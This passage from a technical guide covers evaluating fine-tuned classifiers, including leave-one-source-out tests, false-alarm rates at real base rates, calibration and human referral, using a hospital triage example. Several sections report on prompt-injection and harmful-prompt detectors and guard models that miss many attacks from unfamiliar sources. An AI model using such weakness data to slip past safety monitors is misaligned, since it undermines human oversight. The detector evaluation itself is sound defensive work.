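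Before any repair, the experts should therefore write a second set of pairs from the test reports and keep it from the training team. If possible, a different expert should write these pairs, and they should include some types of edit that the first set lacks. The repaired model should also be tested again on the ordinary validation data, with recall and the false-positive rate reported separately, because the repair may have reduced accuracy there. Neither test covers reports from other hospitals, and repairs have often failed to close the performance gap between hospitals, as the next section describes.

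## Testing on sources the model has not seen

As explained in the first section, test reports from the hospital's own archive can't show whether a model relies on bed codes, because they carry the same codes as the training reports. The team needs test reports from a source where the link between codes and urgency is different or absent.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Suppose four hospitals pool their labelled reports. The team trains on three of them, tests on the fourth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test. This is a leave-one-dataset-out test. For each source $D_i$ in the whole collection $\mathcal{D}$, the result is

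$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\ D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained on every source except $D_i$. The metric can be recall, AUC or any other measure. The team also has to choose the settings, the stopping point and the alarm threshold without using the left-out source.

Each result comes from a different model, and the team will probably deploy another, trained on all four hospitals. The test therefore measures how well models trained this way perform on a new source. The team should report each source separately. If recall is 74%, 71%, 70% and 41%, the mean of 64% does not describe any of the hospitals, and the team needs to find out what is different about the last one.

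A left-out source may still overlap with the training data. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) checks for this by counting the left-out texts that share a run of 13 words with any training text, and by measuring how similar each left-out text is to its nearest neighbour in the training data. Only 14 sources passed both checks.

### A gap of 8 to 16 points for probes

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity applied the test to classifiers of malicious prompts. He used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Two datasets were nearly the same task, so he merged them, which left 17 to hold out. The classifiers were probes, mainly logistic regression on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. The table compares the test with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the whole collection into five random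 parts and tests on each in turn.

| Model that supplied the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, though the rounded figures for the smallest model suggest a slightly larger gap. For Llama, the share of pairs the probe ranked wrongly rose from 4 to 88 in 1,000.

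The drop in performance varied greatly between datasets. On Enron, a collection of ordinary business emails, the Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not. Leaving out SafeGuard, a mixed dataset, lowered accuracy on it only from 97.9% to 96.7%. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet when Fomin left each out, the probe detected 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with probes on 29 datasets. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across the left-out datasets, compared with about 1 point across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. A score on one outside dataset therefore predicts the score on another poorly.

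Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, a probe can label prompts from these datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. This can't fully explain the accuracy gap, which still averaged 12.5 points across five datasets with a real mixture of both classes.

The test can also be too easy if the sources resemble each other. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on either one had improved the probe's accuracy on the other. If two of the four hospitals use the same reporting software, the team should leave them out together.

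### Predicting where a text came from

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw Llama activations that gave the AUC of 0.912, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

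These figures show that the source is easy to recognise, but not that the probe for malicious prompts relies on it. To look for such reliance, Fomin compared each feature's weight $w_j$ in the full probe with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after leaving out dataset $i$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A low value means that the feature loses most of its weight, or changes sign, when one particular dataset is missing. With a cutoff of 0.5, 28% of Llama's 50 most heavily weighted features and 44% of Gemma's depended on a dataset in this way. Llama's share ranged from 14% to 56% with other reasonable cutoffs. Deleting the 14 features identified for Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

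None of seven standard repairs closed the gap either. They included reweighting the datasets and training the classifier so that its internal features would not reveal the source. The overall change ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst repair removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one left-out dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another. Information about the source and about malice seems to overlap, so removing one damages the other. Fomin did not tune the repairs exhaustively, and a better-tuned version might do more.

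The hospitals could train a similar classifier to predict which hospital sent each report. They should do this separately for urgent and routine reports, because otherwise the classifier could use a report's urgency to help identify the hospital. The same check would work for Reflex-Guard, the filter described earlier whose harmless prompts all came from AlpacaEval. If a classifier can easily tell AlpacaEval prompts from other harmless prompts, the filter may have learned to do so too.

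### How far this carries over to fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can change every layer of the language model, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore gives the model more opportunity to learn both the task and the source, so Fomin's gap may differ in size for a fine-tuned model.

In the closest comparable experiment, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa and a similar model, DeBERTa, on 694 prompts from three datasets. It then tested both models on other prompts from those datasets and on prompts from two datasets not used in training, HarmBench and Alpaca. The figures are averages over three random splits.

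| Measure | Same sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, RoBERTa | 0.982 | 0.868 |
| AUC, DeBERTa | 0.986 | 0.854 |
| Recall at a 10% false-positive rate, RoBERTa | 98% | 63% |
| Recall at a 10% false-positive rate, DeBERTa | 97% | 59% |

The AUC fell by 11 and 13 points, within the range Fomin found for probes. But Akinrele and Gowda did not leave out each dataset in turn, and the same-source test contained only 40 harmless prompts. All the new harmful prompts came from HarmBench and all the new harmless ones from Alpaca, so differences between those two collections may have raised or lowered the scores. A simple word-based classifier had a macro F1 of only 0.50 on HarmBench and Alpaca, but it had the best score of all their models, 0.81, on a second outside set with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A team that tested on just one outside set could easily have chosen the wrong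 kind of model.

Released detectors vary just as much. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 of them, mostly fine-tuned BERT-style models, on attacks hidden in material that an AI system reads. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard found 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark, BIPIA, and 2.1% of those in another, AgentDojo. Across all 15 detectors, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.01, so a detector's rank on one did not predict its rank on the other. Ranks by false-positive rate were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and a second benchmark of AI agents at work.

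Some models perform almost as well on new sources. *LLMTrace* (2025) describes a fine-tuned BERT-style model that detects machine-written text. Leaving a whole family of text generators, such as all the Llama models, out of its training data lowered its F1 by less than 1.5 points. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues, described earlier, also did well on outside datasets. But *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) found that detectors trained on scientific abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news articles.

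A team should expect a fine-tuned model to perform somewhat worse on new sources, but it can't predict from these studies how much worse. The test is practical to run with a small model, since four hospitals and five random seeds would take 20 training runs.

### False alarms on harmless text from elsewhere

Shire and Kim (2026) focused on false alarms in *PIDS-Bench*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on about 27,000 prompts, then tested it on new prompts from the same sources and on two sets of harmless prompts that discuss security or give instructions. One set had 872 prompts from public collections, and the other had 600 prompts they wrote.

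On prompts from the same sources as its training data, the model had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. It flagged 31.4% of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48.1% of those the researchers had written. Both sets are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use, but they do show that a high F1 on the training sources is a poor guide to that rate.

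Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. About a third of all the difficult prompts scored above 0.9. If the researchers kept F1 at 0.95 or more, the lowest false-positive rate they could reach on the public prompts averaged 22.6%, even when they chose the threshold after seeing the results.

They then added 419 harmless examples, similar to the ones they had written, to the training data:

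| Harmless test prompts | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |

A team that tested the repair only on its own prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Adding fewer examples (100 to 300) did not clearly change the result on public prompts. Shire and Kim did not try adding training examples that resembled the public prompts, which might work better.

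The wording of the prompts explains part of the difference between the two sets. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 25% of the others. But the collection a prompt came from still mattered after the researchers allowed for this difference in wording. The false-positive rate was 37% on one collection, 18% on another and 5% on the third.

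A change of subject can also cause false alarms in one field and missed attacks in another. A smaller model, DistilBERT, flagged 25% of harmless legal texts but only 0.2% of medical ones. It found at least 99% of attacks worded in legal, medical or financial terms, but only 44% of those worded in programming terms. Its overall F1 on these texts, 0.889, does not show either problem.

One alarm threshold may therefore give very different results at different sources. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own product, checks for this by finding the threshold that would give the intended false-positive rate at each source and comparing it with the common threshold. If a 10% false-positive rate needed a threshold of 0.30 at three hospitals and 0.70 at the fourth, a common threshold of 0.30 would give the fourth hospital's staff far too many false alarms.

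### What a fall on new prompts proves

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports an especially large drop in accuracy. Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model described in the first section, was 91.0% accurate on 1,300 prompts from public collections but 33.8% accurate on 145 new ones. Young suggests that the cause was overfitting to the public collections, or possibly contamination (test examples in the training data), but the drop alone doesn't establish either.

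The two sets had different class mixes. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. Most guards in the study were better at passing harmless prompts than at catching harmful ones, so they would score lower on the new set even if nothing else had changed. Young's totals make it possible to work out recall on harmful prompts, within a few points:

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
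|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |

LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points although its recall barely changed, so the class mix can account for the whole drop. Qwen3Guard did miss far more of the new harmful prompts, but those prompts may have been harder for any guard, even one never trained on a public benchmark. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles expected to succeed, and that the results can't prove contamination.

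Better evidence would come from a new test set written to the same instructions as the public one, with the same class mix and label definitions. The two sets should be equally hard for people, or for models trained on neither. If Qwen3Guard still did much worse on the new set, it probably overfit to the public prompts. Confirming contamination in particular would require checking the training data.

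Liu found that PIGuard's published training data contained 1,116 labelled inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark on which PIGuard did well. None of the attacks in BIPIA's test half appeared word for word in the training data, and restricting the test to that half lowered recall only from 97.9% to 95.1%. But the test half was hardly new to the model, because both halves came from the same generator and used the same kinds of emails, tables and code.

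PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, as short prompts. Liu put all 62 into a different kind of text and tested the detector again. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the texts containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on the exact wording made no visible difference here, but familiarity with BIPIA's format seems to have mattered a lot.

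The format of the instructions around a text can also affect accuracy. Young tested five guard models with seven prompt templates each. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, whereas Qwen3Guard's stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. A team comparing sources should use the same template for all of them and retest if it later changes the template.

### Separating harder texts from unfamiliar ones

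Comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one can help show whether new texts are harder in general or only unfamiliar to the fine-tuned model. Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide data for this comparison in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*. The task was to determine from a clinical note whether the patient had recently been free of seizures. They compared a clinical version of BERT, fine-tuned on 700 notes written by epilepsy specialists, with Llama 2 13B, which received only a prompt.

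| Author of the notes | Test notes | BERT, fine-tuned | Llama 2, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialists | 300 | 84% | 74–76% |
| Other neurologists | 100 | 67% | 76% |
| Clinicians outside neurology | 100 | 52% | 49% |

BERT lost 17 points on notes by other neurologists, but Llama did as well on them as on the specialists' notes. The notes were evidently not harder in general, so BERT had probably learned something particular to how specialists write. On notes by clinicians outside neurology, both models did much worse. The extra loss of the fine-tuned model is

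$$(T_{\text{home}} - T_{\text{new}}) - (P_{\text{home}} - P_{\text{new}})$$

where $T$ is the fine-tuned model's accuracy and $P$ is the prompted model's. Taking 75% as Llama's accuracy on specialists' notes, the extra loss is 18 points for the other neurologists and 6 for the clinicians outside neurology. The second figure could easily be chance with 100 notes. Most of BERT's fall there probably came from notes that were harder to interpret or label.

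The prompted model is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since different notes may be hard for the two models. Ojemann and colleagues also chose the prompt by its results on the specialists' notes, which may have inflated Llama's results there. Even so, the calculation takes almost no extra work for a team that already has a prompted model for comparison. It also affects which model to use, since BERT was clearly better on specialists' notes but Llama was better on notes by other neurologists.

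### Approximating the test with one source

The hospital in the running example has only its own reports, but it can still hold out for testing a subset that resembles the change it expects.

| Reports left out | Change this imitates | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One ward or site | use in a new ward | the label guide and the experts |
| The latest months | use next year | most staff, wards and forms |
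| All reports by doctors | reports from another profession | forms and equipment |

The last row is based on the seizure study, in which the kind of clinician made a large difference. Leaving out only a few nurses would be a weaker test, because the remaining nurses probably write in much the same way. In every case, related reports have to stay together, as in any grouped split.

Leaving out part of the data also shrinks the training set, which can lower the score by itself. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), a study of models trained on headlines, found that the drop in performance from training only on older data came largely from having fewer examples. A control model trained on the same number of examples, drawn from all of the data, helps separate the two effects.

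Intensive care shows why this matters. It filed about 133 of the 160 urgent reports in the training and validation data, so leaving it out leaves only 27 urgent reports to learn from. The hospital could first set aside a third of the intensive care reports as a test. It would then train one model on everything else and another without any intensive care reports. The control would use a random sample from all wards with as many urgent and routine reports as the second model had. The results might be:

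| Training data | Urgent reports in training | Urgent intensive care reports found, out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| All wards | 116 | 36 |
| All wards, reduced sample | 27 | 28 |
| No intensive care | 27 | 22 |

Of the 14 additional misses, 8 come from training on fewer examples and 6 from training on none from that ward. The hospital should average the results over several samples and random seeds. The model trained without intensive care had no bed codes in its training data, so its result doesn't show whether the deployed model relies on them. The edited pairs in the previous section test that directly.

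All of the hospital's wards share a label guide, a reporting culture and many of the same forms. Only external validation, meaning a test on data from another institution, can show how the model performs when these change. The hospital could ask another hospital for 300 randomly chosen recent reports. At a 5% base rate, about 15 would be urgent, which is too few to estimate recall precisely but enough to detect a large drop. If the model's true recall were still 75%, it would find five or fewer of the 15 in less than one in a thousand such tests. The 285 routine reports would give a much more precise estimate of the false-positive rate.

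The two hospitals may also define urgency differently. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested safety classifiers on three new datasets and attributed the classifiers' low precision mainly to different definitions of "harmful". So the first hospital's experts should label the outside reports using their own guide, without seeing the other hospital's labels. If the model does well against their labels but badly against the other hospital's, the hospitals need to agree on a definition before anyone retrains the model.

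The outside reports are only useful as a final test if the team hasn't used them to make decisions. *Baszta* (2026) reports that the developers of a Polish safety classifier could not use the one balanced outside test set that included safe texts, because of a leak into the training data. They also chose their best model using results on other outside data, and they warn that this biases its score even though they set the thresholds on a separate part of those data. If the hospital wants outside reports to help it choose between models, it needs a third hospital for the final test.

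## Measuring rare and costly errors

A model can have higher overall accuracy than another and still make more of the worst mistakes. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* (Lee, Jung et al., 2026) tested two models on 14,832 visits to a children's emergency department in Korea. The models predicted the urgency level that a triage nurse had assigned, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA, received the nurse's notes along with vital signs and other recorded details. XGBoost, the decision-tree program, received the same data except the notes.

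| | Qwen3-8B | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| Recall at level 1 (251 visits) | 38.2% | 52.2% |
| Recall at level 2 (1,418 visits) | 28.1% | 62.2% |
| Severe under-triage (level 1 or 2 rated as 4 or 5) | 97 | 143 |
| Over-triage (any child rated as too urgent) | 3,942 | 2,157 |

The 97 severe errors are 0.65% of all visits. But only the 1,669 children at levels 1 and 2 could suffer this error, and the error rate among them is 5.8%, compared with 8.6% for XGBoost.

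Qwen made fewer severe errors even though it recognised fewer of the most urgent children, apparently because it rated many of them as level 3. A program that put every child at level 3 would make no severe errors but would recognise none of the most urgent children. A useless model can score well on a safety measure, just as it can on accuracy, so recall and the number of false alarms need to be reported too.

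Lee and colleagues trained Qwen by reinforcement learning. The model generated four answers for each child's visit, and a reward function scored them, penalizing answers that underestimated urgency, relative to the nurse's rating, more heavily than answers that overestimated it. The team had about 59,000 visits for training and validation, 18 times the hospital's 3,200 reports, so the hospital can't assume the same method would work with its data.

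The penalty probably made Qwen more cautious, but a different threshold could make XGBoost more cautious too. At the boundary between levels 3 and 4, Qwen missed 414 fewer urgent children than XGBoost and raised 1,182 more false alarms, about three for each miss avoided. XGBoost might have avoided the same misses with fewer false alarms. The study compares the models at only one setting each, so it doesn't show which is safer.

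The researchers also read the four cases in which Qwen rated a level 1 patient as level 4. In one, the model misread the recorded complaint, "DI", as diarrhoea when it meant drug ingestion. Counting errors alone would not have revealed the cause, and a list of local abbreviations might prevent similar mistakes.

### Precision at the real base rate

Many tests contain far more positive cases than real use does, which inflates precision. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

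$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows what happens to a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% when it reads 10,000 reports.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

A team that tested this classifier on equal numbers of urgent and routine reports would expect one in twenty alarms to be false, but in the hospital half the alarms would be false.

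Published results show the same drop. *Baszta*, the Polish safety classifier described earlier, was tested on one collection in which 43.7% of texts were harmful and another in which all were. *Baszta* also cites results from real user traffic, where only a few percent of the input is harmful. On that traffic, a Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters had a precision of 11.4%, and a Polish BERT-style guard had 31.6%. Some of Qwen3Guard's false alarms may reflect a difference in policy, because it covers kinds of harm that the Polish labels leave out.

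Precision also depends on the mix of harmless cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of cases and a threshold meant to find 80% of them, it raised 12 false alarms for every attack it caught, a precision of 7.6%. Precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all were deliberately difficult. A precision figure is therefore only useful if the harmless cases in the test resemble those in real use.

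When positives are rare, the false-positive rate has to fall roughly in proportion to the base rate to keep precision the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that a defence that stops 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of about 48% when attacks are 1% of cases. If attacks are 0.1% of cases, the defence needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% for about the same precision. The paper also recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. The hospital's model, which has a precision of 28% at a base rate of 5%, would have 19% at 3% and 39% at 8%.

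### Setting the threshold from costs and staff time

The hospital should choose its alarm threshold by comparing the weighted error total at each threshold on validation data. If a miss is $\lambda$ times as bad as a false alarm, this total is $\lambda$ times the number of misses plus the number of false alarms. The table gives invented results for five thresholds on the 800 validation reports, assuming the hospital receives 40 reports a day.

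| Urgent found, of 40 | False alarms, of 760 | Alarms a day | Cost, λ = 10 | Cost, λ = 20 | Cost, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 19 | 2 | 199 | 379 | 1,819 |
| 26 | 38 | 3 | **178** | 318 | 1,438 |
| 29 | 76 | 5 | 186 | 296 | 1,176 |
| 34 | 152 | 9 | 212 | **272** | 752 |
| 37 | 304 | 17 | 334 | 364 | **604** |

Few experts could say whether a miss is 20 or 40 times as bad as a false alarm. They may find it easier to compare each row with the next and decide at what point finding more urgent reports no longer justifies the extra false alarms. Finding 34 urgent reports instead of 29 adds 76 false alarms, or about 15 for each extra urgent report. Finding 37 instead of 34 adds about 50 for each.

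Staff time may limit how many urgent reports the hospital can catch. If a nurse can check only six alarms a day, the hospital has to settle for catching 29 of 40, even if the experts think a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the settings in the next row would catch five more urgent reports every 20 days but require about four more checks a day. The people who run the hospital should make that choice, since it concerns staffing as much as the model.

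Costs can also change which model is best. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared open models that had to decide from a prompt whether a text was harmful. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless texts and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% and missed 9%. Hu's formula for the cost per text is

$$R = (1-\pi)\,f + \pi\,\lambda\,m$$

where $m$ is the miss rate. Hu finds OLMo the best choice when at most 5% of texts are harmful and both errors cost the same. But under those conditions a program that flagged nothing would be cheaper still, at 0.05 per text against OLMo's 0.12. At a base rate of 5%, flagging nothing remains cheapest until a miss costs about four times as much as a false alarm, and from there Qwen is cheaper than OLMo. A team should always include "flag nothing" and "flag everything" in such a comparison.

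A threshold that gives the intended recall on validation data may not give it on new data. In the study of hijacked agents, a second detector's threshold was meant to find 80% of attacks but found 68% in the test. With 40 urgent validation reports, the hospital should expect shortfalls of this size by chance alone. It should fix the threshold before the final test and publish the recall from that test, whether or not it meets the target.

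### Calibration

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the hospital can calculate the threshold directly. Flagging a report with probability $p$ of being urgent is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss, $\lambda p$, exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, $1-p$. That gives a threshold of

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

or about 5% when $\lambda$ is 20. This only works if about 5% of the reports to which the model gives a probability of 5% really are urgent. The agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

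The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The team sorts the reports into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap between the mean prediction and the actual share in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of reports in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their mean predicted probability and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that are truly urgent. An overtrained version of the hospital's model might give these results. The last two columns show two ways of correcting the predictions.

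| Predicted probability | Reports | Truly urgent | Mean prediction | Temperature of 2 | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 695 | 11 (1.6%) | 0.5% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 10–50% | 41 | 3 (7%) | 27% | 38% | 11% |
| 50–90% | 23 | 4 (17%) | 71% | 61% | 24% |
| Above 90% | 41 | 22 (54%) | 97% | 85% | 53% |

The ECE before correction is only 5.7 percentage points because most reports are in the lowest bin. Almost half of the reports that the model rates as almost certainly urgent are routine.

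Temperature scaling divides the model's score $z$ by a number $T$ before converting it into a probability. For two classes,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

The program picks the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on validation data. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident, but it doesn't change the order of the reports or which class is more likely for each one, so AUC and accuracy stay the same.

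Raising the temperature may not be enough when a class is rare, because it pulls every probability towards 50%, while the hospital's true probabilities are mostly near 2%. A temperature of 2 improves the high predictions in the table but increases the ECE to 8.8 points, because it raises the 695 lowest predictions too far. Platt scaling replaces $z/T$ with $az+b$, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case with $b=0$. In the table, $a=0.5$ and $b=-1.6$ reduce the ECE to about half a point.

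Platt scaling also corrects the distortion from class weights described in the section on training. For a weight of 19, setting $b$ to $-\ln 19$, or about −2.9, divides the predicted odds by 19 and turns a prediction of 50% back into 5%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that rebalancing the classes made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome and didn't improve the model's AUC. The hospital may therefore gain nothing by using class weights and then correcting for them.

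A correction fitted at one base rate fails at another. If only 1% of reports at a second hospital are urgent, and they resemble those at the first, the odds that a report is urgent are about a fifth as high there, so a prediction of 50% should be lowered to 16%. The second hospital needs some labelled reports of its own to detect the difference. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that teams filtering unpredictable user input often have no suitable validation data.

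### How well calibrated fine-tuned models are

As the training section explained, longer training can make a model overconfident while its accuracy holds steady. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned a BERT-style model of about 395 million parameters on machine-labelled customer messages and similar texts. The model was overconfident on clean labels at every training size from 143 to 2,818 examples.

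| Training examples | Passes | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 74.3% | 6.7 points |
| 143 | 54 | 76.2% | 20.6 points |
| 564 | 4 | 78.7% | 5.3 points |
| 564 | 20 | 80.6% | 13.1 points |

The gains in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The training program had already applied temperature scaling to all these models, but it used a tenth of the training examples to do so, which was only 14 examples in the smallest set.

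Li (2026) got much better results with more data in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*. Li fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on 5,279 questions about whether a treatment in a clinical trial had raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Temperature scaling, with a temperature of 1.34 fitted on 654 validation questions, reduced the ECE on test questions from 3.7 points to 1.7. Li calculated that a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of up to 1.8 points by chance on a test of this size, so the remaining error is within that range. The three answers were all fairly common, so this result is weaker evidence of how well calibrated a model would be on a class that makes up 5% of cases.

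Good calibration doesn't make a classifier useful. A model that gave every report a 5% chance of being urgent would have an ECE of zero but couldn't tell any two reports apart. In Hu's comparison, OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, but it missed more than half of the harmful texts.

### Referring uncertain cases to people

A classifier that acts on its own can pass its least confident answers to a person. The benefit depends on how many of its errors those answers include. Li's model was wrong on 7.3% of all its answers, but on only 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident about. A person who checked the other 243 answers would have seen 64 of the 89 errors.

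Hu found that referring the least confident half of the texts cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo. A poor confidence score can also make referral less useful. In one test in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), referring cases by such a score removed roughly as many right answers as wrong ones. With two classes, temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

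The reviewer also has to be better than the model on the cases referred. Li tried sending the least confident answers to a prompted model with 31 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 92.7% with no referrals to 93.4% with 10% of the questions referred, but fell to 87.7% with half of them referred, because the larger model was right less often than the smaller one.

Referring an item for review lowers the expected cost when the chance that the model is wrong is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used this idea to decide which of a content moderation model's verdicts to refer. They trained a second model to predict whether each verdict was right and set the cut-off for referral on validation data. For GPT-4o-mini, they report that reviewing 148 of about 900 test items cut the total cost from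 $127 to $38.

The $38 can't be the full cost. The 150 wrong verdicts in the test account for the $127, so each cost about $0.85. A review cost 64% as much, or $0.54, so the reviews alone came to $80. The formula behind the $38 counts the saving from each caught error twice, by leaving out the error's cost and then subtracting it as well. Counting it once gives a total of roughly $120, barely less than the $127 with no review. The system did pick out errors well, since about two-thirds of the verdicts it referred were wrong, but review still saved little because it cost so much relative to an error. The hospital is in a better position, because a nurse's check costs far less than a missed report.

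Referring only low-confidence predictions to a person can't catch errors made with high confidence. In the calibration table, 11 of the 40 urgent reports have a predicted probability below 10%. If the hospital sent a nurse only the reports between 10% and 90%, she would read 64 reports, including 7 urgent ones, but none of those 11. Finding these errors requires someone to read a random sample of the reports the model classified as non-urgent, as described in the section on putting the classifier into use.

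### How many urgent reports a test needs

Suppose a model finds 36 of the 40 urgent reports in a test. Its measured recall is 90%, but another 40 reports would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval suits small tests:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

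Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured share, $n$ is the number of cases it is based on and $z$ is 1.96. If the model catches 36 out of 40 urgent reports, the interval runs from 77% to 96%, so the model may miss anywhere from one urgent report in 25 to nearly one in four.

The textbook alternative, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives 81% to 99%, which is too optimistic. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations in which intervals of this kind often captured the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 50 cases and performance was high. If a model finds all 40 reports, the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to miss one.

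The size of $n$ depends on the measure. For recall it is the number of urgent reports, for precision the number of alarms, and for the false-positive rate the number of routine reports. The hospital's test results from the first section have these intervals:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30 of 40 | 60% to 86% |
| Precision | 30 of 106 | 21% to 38% |
| False-positive rate | 76 of 760 | 8% to 12% |

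The test measures false alarms well but missed cases poorly, although missed cases matter more. F1 isn't a simple proportion, so estimating its uncertainty requires a different method. Anglin recommends adding one case to each cell of the confusion matrix, drawing a few thousand random samples from the result, and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of the F1 scores.

Anglin also calculates how many positive cases a test needs for a given precision of the estimate. The hospital would have to label 20 times that many randomly chosen reports.

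| True recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |

Showing that a model almost never misses an urgent report takes even more examples. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of no misses in $n$ urgent reports is $(1-m)^n$. With 40 urgent reports, that chance is still 5% when $m$ is about 7%, so a perfect score on the hospital's test can't rule out a miss rate of 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the model has to catch all of 299 urgent reports. If 5% of reports are urgent, that means labelling about 6,000 unselected reports. If the model misses one, the same claim requires 473 urgent reports.

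The hospital has only 200 urgent reports, so it can't make that claim however well its model performs. It could instead set a target that its test can check. For example, a model that finds 37 of the 40 has an interval that starts at 80%. The hospital should write down its target before the test.

### Related cases and subgroups

These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If one nurse wrote ten of the urgent reports and the model struggles with her style, the ten results carry less information than ten reports by different people. When each person wrote $B$ reports, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

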